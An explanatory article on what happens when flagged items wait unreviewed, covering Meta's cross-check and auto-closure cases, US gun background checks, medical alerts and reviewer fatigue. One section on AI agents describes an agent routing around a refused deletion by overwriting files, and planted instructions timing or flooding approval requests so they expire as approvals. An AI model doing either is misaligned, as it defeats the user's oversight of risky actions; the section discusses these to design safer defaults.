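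The same regional teams served both queues and had to review listed users' posts first. They worked on the general queue in whatever time was left, with help from some outside contractors when Meta made them available. Meanwhile, the algorithm kept adding newer posts that ranked higher. When reviewers were short, a listed celebrity's post therefore stayed up longer, while an ordinary user's post was more likely to come down without a second review.

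Delaying the penalty is a poor compromise for posts that time out. If a post's harm and value both come from its views, removing it after three days, as in the illustration above, has seven-eighths of the effect of leaving it up permanently and one-eighth of the effect of removing it immediately. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from those two options, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. Only posts that a reviewer reaches benefit from the delay. The author of a harmless post that times out may also get a strike against their account, and the delay doesn't make the strike less severe.

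### What the overturn rate says about timed-out posts

When reviewers reached a post in the general queue, they usually reversed the system's first decision. They did so for about 80 percent of the posts they reviewed in February 2022 and about 70 percent from March to May. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was very likely penalising a significant number of harmless posts when they timed out.

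When a post timed out, Meta went back to the decision that its systems or moderators had already made. This default may not be the harmless third kind in the derivation, because the algorithm had since selected the post for the queue, partly because that decision seemed likely to be a mistake. The selection was new evidence in the post's favour, so the first decision was no longer necessarily the best guess. If 75 percent of timed-out posts were harmless, removing them would have been the better default only if a harmful post did more than three times as much damage as a mistaken removal.

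The true share could be quite different, because the reviewed posts were not a random sample of the queue. Suppose 1,000 posts enter the queue and reviewers reach the 600 with the highest ranks, overturning 450 decisions. If the same 75 percent rate applied to the other 400, Meta would wrongly penalise 300 of them. But likely mistakes get higher ranks, so the rate among the unreviewed posts may be lower. If it were 40 percent, Meta would wrongly penalise 160 of them, and with a = b, removal would be the better default.

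Other factors could make the difference smaller, or even make the error rate higher among timed-out posts. Four of the five ranking factors don't directly measure the chance of a mistake, so a very likely mistake on a quiet topic could rank below a less likely one that many people would see. Meta also decided how much review capacity each market got, so timed-out posts probably came disproportionately from markets with few reviewers. If automated systems were also weaker in the languages used there, more of the original decisions in those markets would have been wrong.

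The overturn rate is also limited because it measures disagreement between two judgements, and the second may be wrong. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. Having careful reviewers check a random sample of timed-out posts would give a direct estimate of how many penalties were wrong. The Board's conclusion that there were many mistakes is well supported, but without such a sample, the 70 to 80 percent rate can't simply be applied to the posts that nobody reviewed.

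### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta stop running cross-check with a backlog, but not by having the algorithm select fewer posts. Meta agreed and committed to clearing the backlog of listed users' posts. It also promised time targets for reviews and contingency plans for surges.

Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). The Board also reported that, for 90 percent of the review jobs created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolve them was 96 percent shorter than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours, early enough to prevent many of a harmful post's views. The figure excludes the other 10 percent of jobs, which would probably include a post that waited 222 days.

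A queue can also get shorter without more reviews. Meta wrote that a key way it avoids a backlog in the general queue is to let posts time out after a certain period, "cascading" to the previous decision. It said it would explore doing the same for listed users when volumes spike. That would replace an open-ended wait with a default of reject and treat the two groups more equally, but part of the drop in waiting time would come from posts that nobody reviewed again.

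Some posts now get a different default while they wait. Meta said that it already removes some extremely harmful content before the extra review and makes some other content less visible, and that it would look for further options. This fits the derivation, since a larger a makes it worse to leave a post public while it waits. Hiding a post is also easier to undo than 56 million views, although the author of a harmless post about a current event may still lose most of the audience.

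The Board proposed using past overturn rates to decide how quickly the original penalty should apply. For instance, if reviewers rarely overturned decisions about a certain type of violation, posts of that type could come down sooner. Meta rejected the idea, replying that using historical data this way could create an assumption of a violation before the review, and that generalising by region would be unfair.

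The objection is partly reasonable for regions and languages, since one user would lose a post because of what others who speak the same language had written. It is weaker as a defence of the existing default, which penalises every post that times out on the assumption that it is a violation, even for types of post where reviewers usually find none. With overturn rates for each type of violation, Meta could at least base that assumption on evidence, provided that it corrected for how it chose the reviewed posts.

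The two queues still existed in November 2024, when Meta last updated its description of the programme. Meta had renamed the queue for listed users that April.

### Gun sales after three business days

US background checks for gun buyers are an older three-way system that doesn't use AI. A licensed dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or to a state agency that runs its own checks. Computers search criminal, immigration and other records, and the dealer gets one of three main answers: proceed, denied or delayed. A delay means the search found something that might disqualify the buyer, such as a criminal charge with no recorded outcome. An examiner then tries to find out more, often by contacting state or local authorities.

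The default is to reject the sale while the buyer waits. If there is no final answer after three business days, the dealer decides whether to complete it. The Justice Department notes that some states have longer waiting periods.

The examiner's work continues after the third day. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2019) explains that an unresolved check stays in the examiner's queue for up to 30 days, and that the FBI deletes the record after 88. If an examiner discovers in the meantime that the buyer was not allowed to have a gun, and the dealer has already sold them one, the FBI asks the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to retrieve it.

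The Congressional Research Service's *Firearm Background Checks Under H.R. 8 and H.R. 1446* (2022) gives average results for the checks that the FBI ran from 2014 to 2021:

| Final result | Share of FBI checks |
|---|---|
| Approved | 96.3% |
| Denied | 1.2% |
| Never resolved | 2.5% |

There were about two unresolved checks for every denial. A Justice Department inspector general found that the FBI failed to complete 1.3 million checks between fiscal year 2003 and May 2013, according to Roll Call's *FBI never completes hundreds of thousands of gun checks* (2019). That is about 120,000 a year.

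An unresolved check doesn't necessarily mean that a dealer sold a gun or that the buyer was ineligible. The FBI ran 8.2 million checks in 2018, and at the eight-year average rate, about 205,000 of them would have remained unresolved. If examiners would have denied these at the same rate as the checks they resolved, about 2,500 of the buyers were ineligible. The real number is probably higher, because a check is delayed only when something suspicious turns up. At a denial rate of 10 percent, it would be about 20,000. As with Meta's timed-out posts, the rate among resolved cases is a poor guide to the rate among unresolved ones, but here the direction of the error is clearer.

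Correcting a mistake after the default has taken effect takes a lot of work. From 1998 to 2018, the FBI sent ATF an average of 3,600 requests a year to retrieve guns, the Congressional Research Service reports. Late denials accounted for 32 percent of the investigations ATF opened in fiscal year 2003 and 53 percent in 2013. ATF referred only 38 of the 3,933 late denials it processed in fiscal year 2017 to federal prosecutors, who took nine to court.

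The default became controversial after a gunman murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. He had bought a pistol after the three-day limit passed with his check unresolved. Gun control advocates call the rule the "Charleston loophole" and want more time for checks. Gun rights supporters say the government should make checks faster and more accurate, so that they don't delay eligible buyers or miss ineligible ones. The shooting supports part of each argument. An internal FBI inspection found that access to another police database could have helped reveal an arrest record that might have justified a denial, though nobody has established that it would have.

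A longer deadline would probably help more here than in the overloaded moderation queue described earlier, where a longer wait didn't give reviewers more hours to work. An examiner waiting for a county court to send a record can use the extra days. In the 2014 to 2021 figures, about 8.6 percent of checks took longer than the three days after which a dealer is free to sell, and examiners eventually resolved roughly two-thirds of those.

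The time limit also protects buyers, because without it officials could block a lawful purchase by leaving the check unfinished, and some would do so by mistake. From 2014 to 2021, buyers appealed nearly 443,000 denials and the FBI overturned about 86,000, or roughly a fifth, most often because it had confused the buyer with someone else. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2021 would have kept a default in the buyer's favour but lengthened the wait. After ten business days, the buyer could have petitioned for a decision, and the dealer could have gone ahead if none came within another ten days.

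In 2022 Congress made a narrower change, giving officials up to ten business days in total to check buyers under 21 whose juvenile records might disqualify them. If officials don't finish in that time, the law requires that the sale be allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024). By January 2024 the new rules had blocked 527 sales to people under 21. The additional checks caught some ineligible buyers, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of the longer deadline from the effect of searching juvenile records.

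### When nobody answers an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers can make it ask a person before it takes a risky step, such as deleting files or sending money. If the person is asleep or in a meeting, the request waits, and the software around the agent needs a default for when the wait runs out, as a moderation queue does.

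Going ahead without an answer is the most dangerous option when a mistake is hard to undo. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, there is a 5 percent chance that this would destroy something important, and such a loss would be 50 times as costly as wrongly refusing. With b = 1, a = 50, d = 0.1 and a 50 percent chance that someone answers in time, the choices have these expected costs:

| Choice | Expected cost |
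|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 2.5 |
| Never delete | 0.95 |
| Ask, and delete if nobody answers | 1.3 |
| Ask, and don't delete if nobody answers | 0.525 |

With the same person, agent and chance of an answer, asking is the best choice if an unanswered request counts as a refusal, but if it counts as approval, it would be better to leave the folder alone without asking. Treating unanswered requests as approved would also be easy to exploit. Someone who had planted malicious instructions in a document the agent was reading could make it send its request at three in the morning, or send so many requests that most of them timed out.

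When silence is treated as a refusal, an agent may still look for another way to finish the task, whereas a rejected post in a moderation queue stays rejected. An agent that can't delete a folder, for example, might overwrite the files instead, which could be just as harmful and might not trigger a request for review. The refusal therefore has to cover the effect the person was asked about, not only the particular command. It also helps to record that nobody answered, because a timeout, unlike a real refusal, doesn't show what the user wants.

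Pausing until someone answers avoids both problems if nothing else depends on the task. But the approval can be based on out-of-date information. A person who approves the deletion at nine in the morning is relying on a description from the night before, and a colleague may have added files to the folder since then. The agent should check the folder before it acts, and ask again if it has changed. Someone may also approve a whole night's requests without reading them.

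Stopping the task is safest when the agent can leave things in good order, but it often leaves long jobs unfinished. If a job needs ten approvals and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time, the agent finishes only about 35 percent of such jobs. The rest stop partway through, perhaps with half of a company's customer records in the old database and half in the new one. An agent that has to stop when nobody answers should therefore ask for approval before it starts a group of connected changes, or be able to reverse the ones it has already made.

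## How do flagged items go unreviewed without anyone noticing?

Silent expiry happens when a deferred item leaves the queue unreviewed and nobody tells the people affected. For example, a report about a social media post may go unread without any visible sign. The platform records the report as closed, sends a standard message to the person who made it, and leaves the post up with no label to show that it was never reviewed. By contrast, when an AI agent stops because nobody approved its next step, its user will probably notice the unfinished job.

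### Reports that close after 48 hours

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an example. An Instagram account that shared only AI-generated or altered images of Indian women posted a nude picture resembling a public figure from India. A user reported it as pornography. No moderator reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta decided that leaving the picture up had been a mistake, and removed it, only after the user went to the Board and the Board took the case.

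Meta told the Board that a report is eligible for automatic closing if Meta's technology does not detect a high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviews the report within 48 hours. The rule covers every type of violation except child sexual abuse material.

Under this rule, if the classifier scores a harmful picture too low, the report may rank so far down the queue that no moderator reaches it in two days, and the same low score then allows the system to close it. A second report about the picture will probably end the same way, because the picture hasn't changed. If each report had an independent 20 percent chance of review, nine reports would give an 87 percent chance of at least one review, but if all nine depend on one score, the chance could still be 20 percent.

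Automatic closing also leaves a post as it is, so a reported post stays up, a removed post stays down, and whoever asked for the review loses either way. The Board's decision covered a second AI-generated image, this one of an American public figure, which Meta's image-matching software had removed. The person who posted it appealed, and the system automatically closed that appeal as well, although the Board agreed that this removal was right.

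The Board warned that users may not know about automatic closing, or that an appeal may never get a review. It thought even a 48-hour wait could be harmful for images like these. It did not recommend changing the rule because it didn't have enough information about how Meta used automatic closing across its other policies.

### Six reports about one post

In September 2020, an Instagram user with about 9,000 followers posted a meme of the cartoon character Squidward with false claims that cast doubt on the Holocaust. Five weeks later, Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. The post stayed up for almost three years, although users reported it six times for hate speech. The Oversight Board gave this timeline when it announced the case.

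| Period | Requests for review | How many a person looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 4 reports | 1 |
| After the ban | 2 reports | 1 |
| May 2023 | 1 appeal | 0 |

Both human reviewers found no violation. The first may have followed the rules of the time, since Meta had not yet added the explicit ban, but the second reviewed the post after the ban was added and should have applied it. Meta's automated systems handled the other four reports. They classified the post as harmless in some cases and closed the report without a decision in others.

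The closures resulted from what Meta called its COVID-19 automation policies, which it introduced in 2020 to send fewer reports to human reviewers while keeping potentially "high-risk" ones open. The policies were still in force in May 2023, when one of the people who had reported the post appealed and the system closed the appeal. By then, as the Oversight Board pointed out, the World Health Organization and the United States had declared the public health emergency over.

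A review of the appeal might not have removed the post, since a person had already cleared it under the new rule, but it would have been another chance to catch the violation. If a new reviewer had a 50 percent chance of spotting it, closing the appeal without review raised the probability that the post would stay up after the appeal from 50 to 100 percent.

Meta could not easily have found the problem in its own statistics, because reviewers recorded violations as "hate speech" without marking which ones were Holocaust denial. The Board asked for more detailed measurement. Meta replied that using one label for all harmful stereotypes improved its classifiers, but agreed to analyse its accuracy on Holocaust denial in selected markets and share the results with the Board.

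The Board also asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended the pandemic policies. In Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post*, last updated in March 2024, the company said it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic's shortage of reviewers. The configuration had changed, but engineers had kept the old COVID-19 label internally because it would have been technically difficult to change. Meta no longer showed users a message about the pandemic and instead told them that the result was a "standard decision made by our technology as intended".

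This answers part of the Board's question. Meta said it was implementing the recommendation in full, but it didn't list the policies or say when each one ended, which the Board required for the recommendation to count as complete. The new message may also be less informative than the old one, which mentioned COVID-19, so users could at least guess that reviewers were in short supply. A "standard decision" could mean that a model examined the post and found it harmless or that nobody reached the appeal in time, and a user deciding whether to complain again would want to know which.

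### Closed is not the same as reviewed

The same ambiguity can mislead the company. In a hypothetical week with 10,000 appeals, reviewers decide 2,500 and reverse the original decision in 750 of those. The system closes the other 7,500 when their time runs out.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Appeals closed within the time limit | 100% |
| Completion rate | 25% |
| Overturn rate among reviewed appeals | 30% |
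| Reversals as a share of all closed appeals | 7.5% |

A manager who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that the team was prompt and the original decisions were good. Cutting reviewers would make the last figure look even better, because fewer reviews produce fewer reversals.

A simple, separate status for expired items would prevent this confusion. On X, users can propose notes that add context to a post, and other users rate the notes before X publishes them. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that community notes are no match* reports that 87.7 percent of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 remained in a category called "Needs More Ratings". Outsiders could calculate this figure because the undecided notes had their own label.

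### Videos that fact-checkers never reached

Outside the United States, Meta sends possible misinformation to independent fact-checking organisations, which choose items from a queue. If no fact-checker picks an item within seven days, it drops out of the queue. Meta says this is because posts get most of their views early, according to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*.

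The decision concerns a video from March 2025, shortly after the arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. It showed a protest in Serbia, with added chanting and text that made it look like a rally for Duterte in the Netherlands. A classifier flagged it as possible misinformation and queued it for fact-checkers, who had too many posts to get to it. The video received around 100,000 views. Fact-checkers had already rated several similar videos false, but this version included a patriotic song, and Meta's matching software did not classify it as a near-copy.

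A user reported a reshared copy of the video. Meta closed the report without prioritizing it for human review, but a person did review the user's appeal and left the post up. The Board agreed that the post didn't break the rules on what Meta removes. But the classifier had put the post in the fact-checking queue because the video might be misleading, and the appeal didn't settle whether it was. The post could therefore have been correctly recorded as reviewed by a person while that question remained unanswered.

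When the Board took the case, Meta put the post in the queue again, and again nobody rated it. By then the post was more than two months old. Meta gave its age and small current audience as reasons for not adding a warning label, so the delay became a reason not to act. The Board thought the post should have had a label from the start.

The Oversight Board criticised Meta for not giving posts about Duterte's arrest special priority. A later case suggests that priority alone is not enough. The Board's *Video generado con IA en el conflicto entre Israel e Irán* examines an AI-generated video that appeared on Facebook two days into the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The video purported to show ruined buildings in Haifa, Israel. The page that posted it claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers.

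Meta had designated the war a "Trending Event", which gives fact-checkers a separate view of related posts. A classifier sent the video to them on the day it appeared, but they never rated it. Six users also reported it nine times in total, but Meta's systems did not prioritise any of the reports for human review. The video received more than 700,000 views. The Board noted that this outcome was not unusual, because Meta flags more possible misinformation than fact-checkers can review.

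After the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, which also removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its audience.

### Posts that never joined a queue

Some items go unreviewed because the system decided them itself. During the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in summer 2024, Facebook users reported three posts that supported the violence. The first called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two used images that were probably AI-generated. The second post showed a giant man chasing Muslim men, with a time and place to gather, and the third showed Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a toddler.

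Meta's automated tools classified all three posts as harmless. The users appealed, and automated systems upheld the decisions. No person had assessed any of the posts when the users appealed to the Board, according to the Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots*. People at Meta reviewed the posts only after the Board selected the cases. They then removed the post about mosques and kept the two images. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) found that Meta should have removed all three.

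Someone who reported one of these posts would have seen much the same result as if the report had expired, but the two problems have different causes and remedies.

| Case | What ended the request | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of an Indian public figure | No review within 48 hours | Silent expiry |
| Fact-check of the Duterte video | No review within seven days | Silent expiry |
| Fact-check of the Haifa video | Fact-checkers never reached it | Silent expiry |
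| UK riot posts | Automated judgement, confirmed by automation | Never deferred |
| Holocaust-denial post | Automated judgements, automatic closures and two human reviews | A mixture |

Hiring more moderators would reduce the number of reports that expire. But Meta's classifiers were confident enough to decide on the riot posts without a person, so more moderators would have helped there only if Meta had also changed which posts its systems deferred. The completion rate also leaves out items that a system decides itself. Because it counts only deferred items, a company can raise it by deferring fewer of them, or by limiting the number of alerts, as U.S. Bank did with its checks for suspicious transactions.

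The Board recommended that in future crises Meta flag posts that could lead to imminent violence for its in-house reviewers, who would then guide the larger force of moderators. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), Meta responded that it already had a way to do this. Its framework, updated in the summer of 2024, uses signals such as a rise in user reports and gaps in its standard detection tools. Staff can then direct moderators to send certain posts to specialist teams, which work to time limits. This might catch another surge of violent posts, but moderators can pass on only the posts that the system has shown them.

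The Oversight Board returned to automated appeals in June 2026 with *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision about a permanently disabled account. The case drew more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who had lost their own accounts. Commenters often described decisions that appeared to involve no human at any stage, and some said Meta had denied their appeals within moments.

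The Board called this evidence anecdotal, and people who lost an appeal were more likely to write in than people who won one. If the accounts are accurate, though, the appeals that failed within moments probably never waited for a reviewer, because an appeal that waits and times out takes hours or days to fail.

According to the Board, an appeal isn't effective if it reruns the same automated process on the same inputs. If a model gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and everyone appeals, running the same model again leaves all 500 errors in place. A different check that also errs 5 percent of the time, independently of the first, would leave only 25 of them, though it would also wrongly reverse some correct decisions. The Board wanted companies to consider users' written reasons and prioritize borderline cases for human review. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles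 and made no formal recommendations.

### Unopened alerts in medicine

Missed items are easier to measure in hospitals because an electronic medical record can log whether a doctor opened an alert. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas, Mani and colleagues, 2009) used such logs at a US Department of Veterans Affairs clinic. The alerts came from radiologists who had marked scans as abnormal, so the study tests the review queue and not an AI system.

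Of 123,638 imaging studies, 1,196 produced an alert. Clinicians left 217 of these alerts, or 18 percent, unopened for two weeks. When the researchers checked what had happened to the patients after four weeks, they found that 92 of the 1,196 alerts, or 7.7 percent, had no timely follow-up.

Follow-up was missing for 9.7 percent of unopened alerts and 7.3 percent of opened ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some doctors who didn't open the alert presumably learned of the result another way, such as by phone. Because most alerts were opened, over three-quarters of the failures (about 71 of 92) involved an opened alert. A hospital that checked only unopened alerts would have missed these.

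Alerts sent to two clinicians had about twice the odds of remaining unopened as alerts sent to one, perhaps because each recipient expected the other to act. A review queue that several teams share could have the same weakness if no particular person is responsible for each item.

### Child-abuse tips

Meta exempts child sexual abuse material from the 48-hour rule, so those reports stay open on its platforms, but they can still get stuck later. US platforms send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse, which passes them to the police. Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues (2024), in *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, found that the volume overwhelmed officers. Two tips could look identical, each describing a person who had uploaded one file, even though one led nowhere and the other led to a child the uploader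 was abusing.

The reporting form lets a platform state whether one of its employees viewed the file. If the platform doesn't say that someone did, investigators may need a warrant to open the file because of US constitutional limits on searches. Automated detection can therefore save moderators' time and produce more tips while making each tip slower for officers to assess.

### Which items and groups miss out

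The Board's cases suggest which flagged items are at risk of going unreviewed, but they can't show how often it happens. The Board chooses cases for their importance, from appeals by people persistent enough to go beyond Meta. In the riots decision, the Board said it did not know what share of the false posts fact-checkers had reviewed.

A classifier may miss an image's meaning when no single word expresses it. Research for the Board found that terms such as "Holohoax" had become much less common on Meta's platforms after the 2020 ban, while memes and altered spellings continued to spread Holocaust denial. The posts that remained were, in part, the ones that automated systems were worst at recognising. A post with a small audience may also be less likely to be reviewed when a queue ranks items by expected views. The Squidward meme had only about 1,000 views, but the Haifa video had 700 times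 as many and did no better, so reach cannot be the whole explanation.

Language and location affect how likely a post is to be reviewed and how visible it is while it waits. During the war in 2025, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and in the Philippines, where the person who posted the Haifa video was based, but none in Iran. Some of Meta's systems make a post less visible while it waits for a fact-checker and others don't, depending partly on the country and language. A post in a language with few fact-checkers may therefore wait longer with fewer restrictions.

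Differences in deferral rates and reviewer numbers multiply. A platform might receive 950,000 posts a day in a major language and 50,000 in a smaller one. If its classifier is less certain in the smaller language, it would defer a larger share of those posts, and there would be fewer people to review them.

| | Major language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Deferral rate | 1% | 5% |
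| Deferred posts | 9,500 | 2,500 |
| Completion rate | 90% | 40% |
| Never reviewed | 950 | 1,500 |

The smaller language accounts for 5 percent of the posts but 61 percent of the unreviewed ones. The platform's overall completion rate, about 80 percent, does not show this disparity.

A model can also disadvantage a group by deferring too few of that group's cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) used five image and text datasets to test models that abstain when their confidence is low. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on the remaining items, but it often widened the accuracy gap between groups and lowered accuracy for some groups. This happens when a model is confidently wrong about many members of a group. Raising the confidence threshold then removes low-confidence correct answers first and leaves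 the confident mistakes, which no reviewer sees.

People with influence can sometimes get around the queue. Meta gave celebrities on its cross-check lists an extra review before penalizing them, and the journalist in the June 2026 account decision knew people who worked at Meta. An Instagram user had twice posted her picture with a bullseye over her face, and Meta did not promptly review either post. She complained to her contacts, who escalated it, but after the first internal review Meta removed a different post that insulted her. Meta identified the two threats and disabled the account only after a second escalation. The Board concluded that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

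## How good is the review that does take place?

The completion rate counts a deferred item as reviewed once a person has made a decision on it, even if that person clicked a button without reading the item. Reviewers who face a long queue can raise the completion rate by skimming every item instead of skipping some, but they may catch fewer errors that way.

The share of harmful posts that reviewers catch is the completion rate times the detection rate, which is the share of harmful posts they recognise among those they read. At a 3 percent deferral rate, the earlier platform defers 30,000 posts a day and has enough reviewers to read 18,000 carefully. Suppose 3,000 of the deferred posts are harmful and reviewers are as likely to reach these as the others.

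| How reviewers work | Completion rate | Detection rate | Harmful posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and skip the rest | 60% | 90% | 1,620 |
| Read everything a little too fast | 100% | 70% | 2,100 |
| Skim everything | 100% | 40% | 1,200 |

Looking at all 30,000 posts means spending 40 percent less time on each. That is worthwhile if the detection rate stays above 54 percent, so some hurrying is sensible. But the platform's ordinary records include the completion rate and not the detection rate, so the last two rows look the same in them. A skimmed post can also be harder to correct than a skipped one, because the platform has recorded that a person cleared it.

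### Attention during a long watch

In experiments published from 1948 onward, Norman Mackworth had people watch or listen for brief, occasional signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that they detected fewer signals after the first half hour. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, but a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

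In a later experiment, participants watched a clock-like device for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Over time, they missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. Both effects were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. A tired moderator might find it harder to tell a threat from a joke, or might tell them apart as well as ever but want stronger evidence before removing anything. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop paying attention some of the time. A moderator who pays attention to only four-fifths of harmful posts, and catches 90 percent of those, catches 72 percent overall. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone can't separate these explanations. Counting false alarms as well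 helps, because a moderator who wants stronger evidence will also remove fewer harmless posts.

These findings may not transfer fully to review queues. Mackworth's signals were brief, whereas a deferred post stays on the screen until the moderator moves on. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 deferred pictures of galaxies, and their accuracy did not fall between the start and the end. But the researchers chose that number of pictures to avoid tiring anyone, and a moderator's shift is longer and often more distressing. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a deferral algorithm that accounts for experts getting tired, but the researchers simulated the fatigue instead of measuring it.

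### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and their targets can be even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

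Searchers may miss rare targets because they give up sooner after "nothing there" has been the right answer many times in a row. Their attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that this is the main cause, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time.

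A deferral system determines how rare the targets in its queue are. If the scores are accurate, every post deferred under the original band of 0.1 to 0.9 has at least a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If the platform lowers the bottom edge to 0.02 to catch more harm, as in the earlier example, most of the added posts might score around 0.03, and only about one in 33 would be harmful. Moderators might then miss a larger share of the harmful posts that reach them.

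Deferral can also make rare cases more common in the review queue. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10 percent of all scans, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed-lung scans. If 3 percent of incoming scans also showed a collapsed lung, those scans would make up roughly 12 to 16 percent of the queue.

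In one experiment, participants sorted pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The researchers varied the proportion of each, and an uneven mix had an unexpected effect.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worst on smooth galaxies when they were common, the opposite of what would be expected from the baggage experiment. Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. When people in the lopsided groups switched answers, they were more likely to be wrong after a longer run.

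The results may conflict because the tasks differed. A baggage screener searches for a small object in a cluttered picture and can stop looking too early. Someone sorting galaxies sees the whole object at once and decides how to classify it. Moderators do both kinds of work when they look for one threat in an hour of video or judge whether a short joke is hateful, so rarity may not affect all of their decisions in the same way.

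### Repeated alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Studies have found that they dismiss 49 to 96 percent, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The researchers examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at New York health centres. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

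Acceptance of reminders fell by 30 percent for each extra reminder a clinician received per visit. A clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague was therefore about half as likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders were repeats of this kind.

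The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time either, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response to an alert about a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians and did not assign them different numbers of alerts, so it can't prove that repetition caused the dismissals, but it suggests that removing duplicates would help more than reducing the number of patients each clinician sees.

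Doctors who override an alert may still act on it. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Their most common reason, given 33 percent of the time, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Another 27 percent of the time, they said they would adjust the dose. If those answers were honest, the alerts often influenced treatment even though the doctors went ahead with the prescription. But the doctors may have picked whichever answer closed the window fastest.

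Some alerts keep doctors' attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the annual rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40 percent when the patient had already taken such a drug, compared with about 96 percent otherwise. This difference suggests that they were thinking about the patient, since responding by reflex would have produced similar rates for both groups.

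Acceptance was higher still in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, another Saudi study, where physicians accepted 71 to 78 percent of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit. Heavy dismissal of alerts is therefore common but not inevitable. Relevance and timing probably matter a great deal. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and being asked to update something else.

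### The machine's suggestion

A reviewer who sees the answer the model would have given may adopt it. This is a particular danger with deferred items, because the model defers the items it is most likely to get wrong.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether each of 80 deferred photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them, and varied what participants read beside each one.

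| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% accuracy |
| The model deferred | 61.9% accuracy |
| The model's prediction only, where it was wrong | 41.9% accuracy |

For photographs that the model had misjudged, people's accuracy averaged 50.6 percent under the other messages, about the same as guessing. Showing only the wrong prediction lowered it well below that. Compared with no message, correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 8.7.

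Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants realised the picture would be difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure effort. They also warn that the result may not hold for other tasks or for experts. A moderation platform could repeat the experiment cheaply by hiding the classifier's score from some reviewers.

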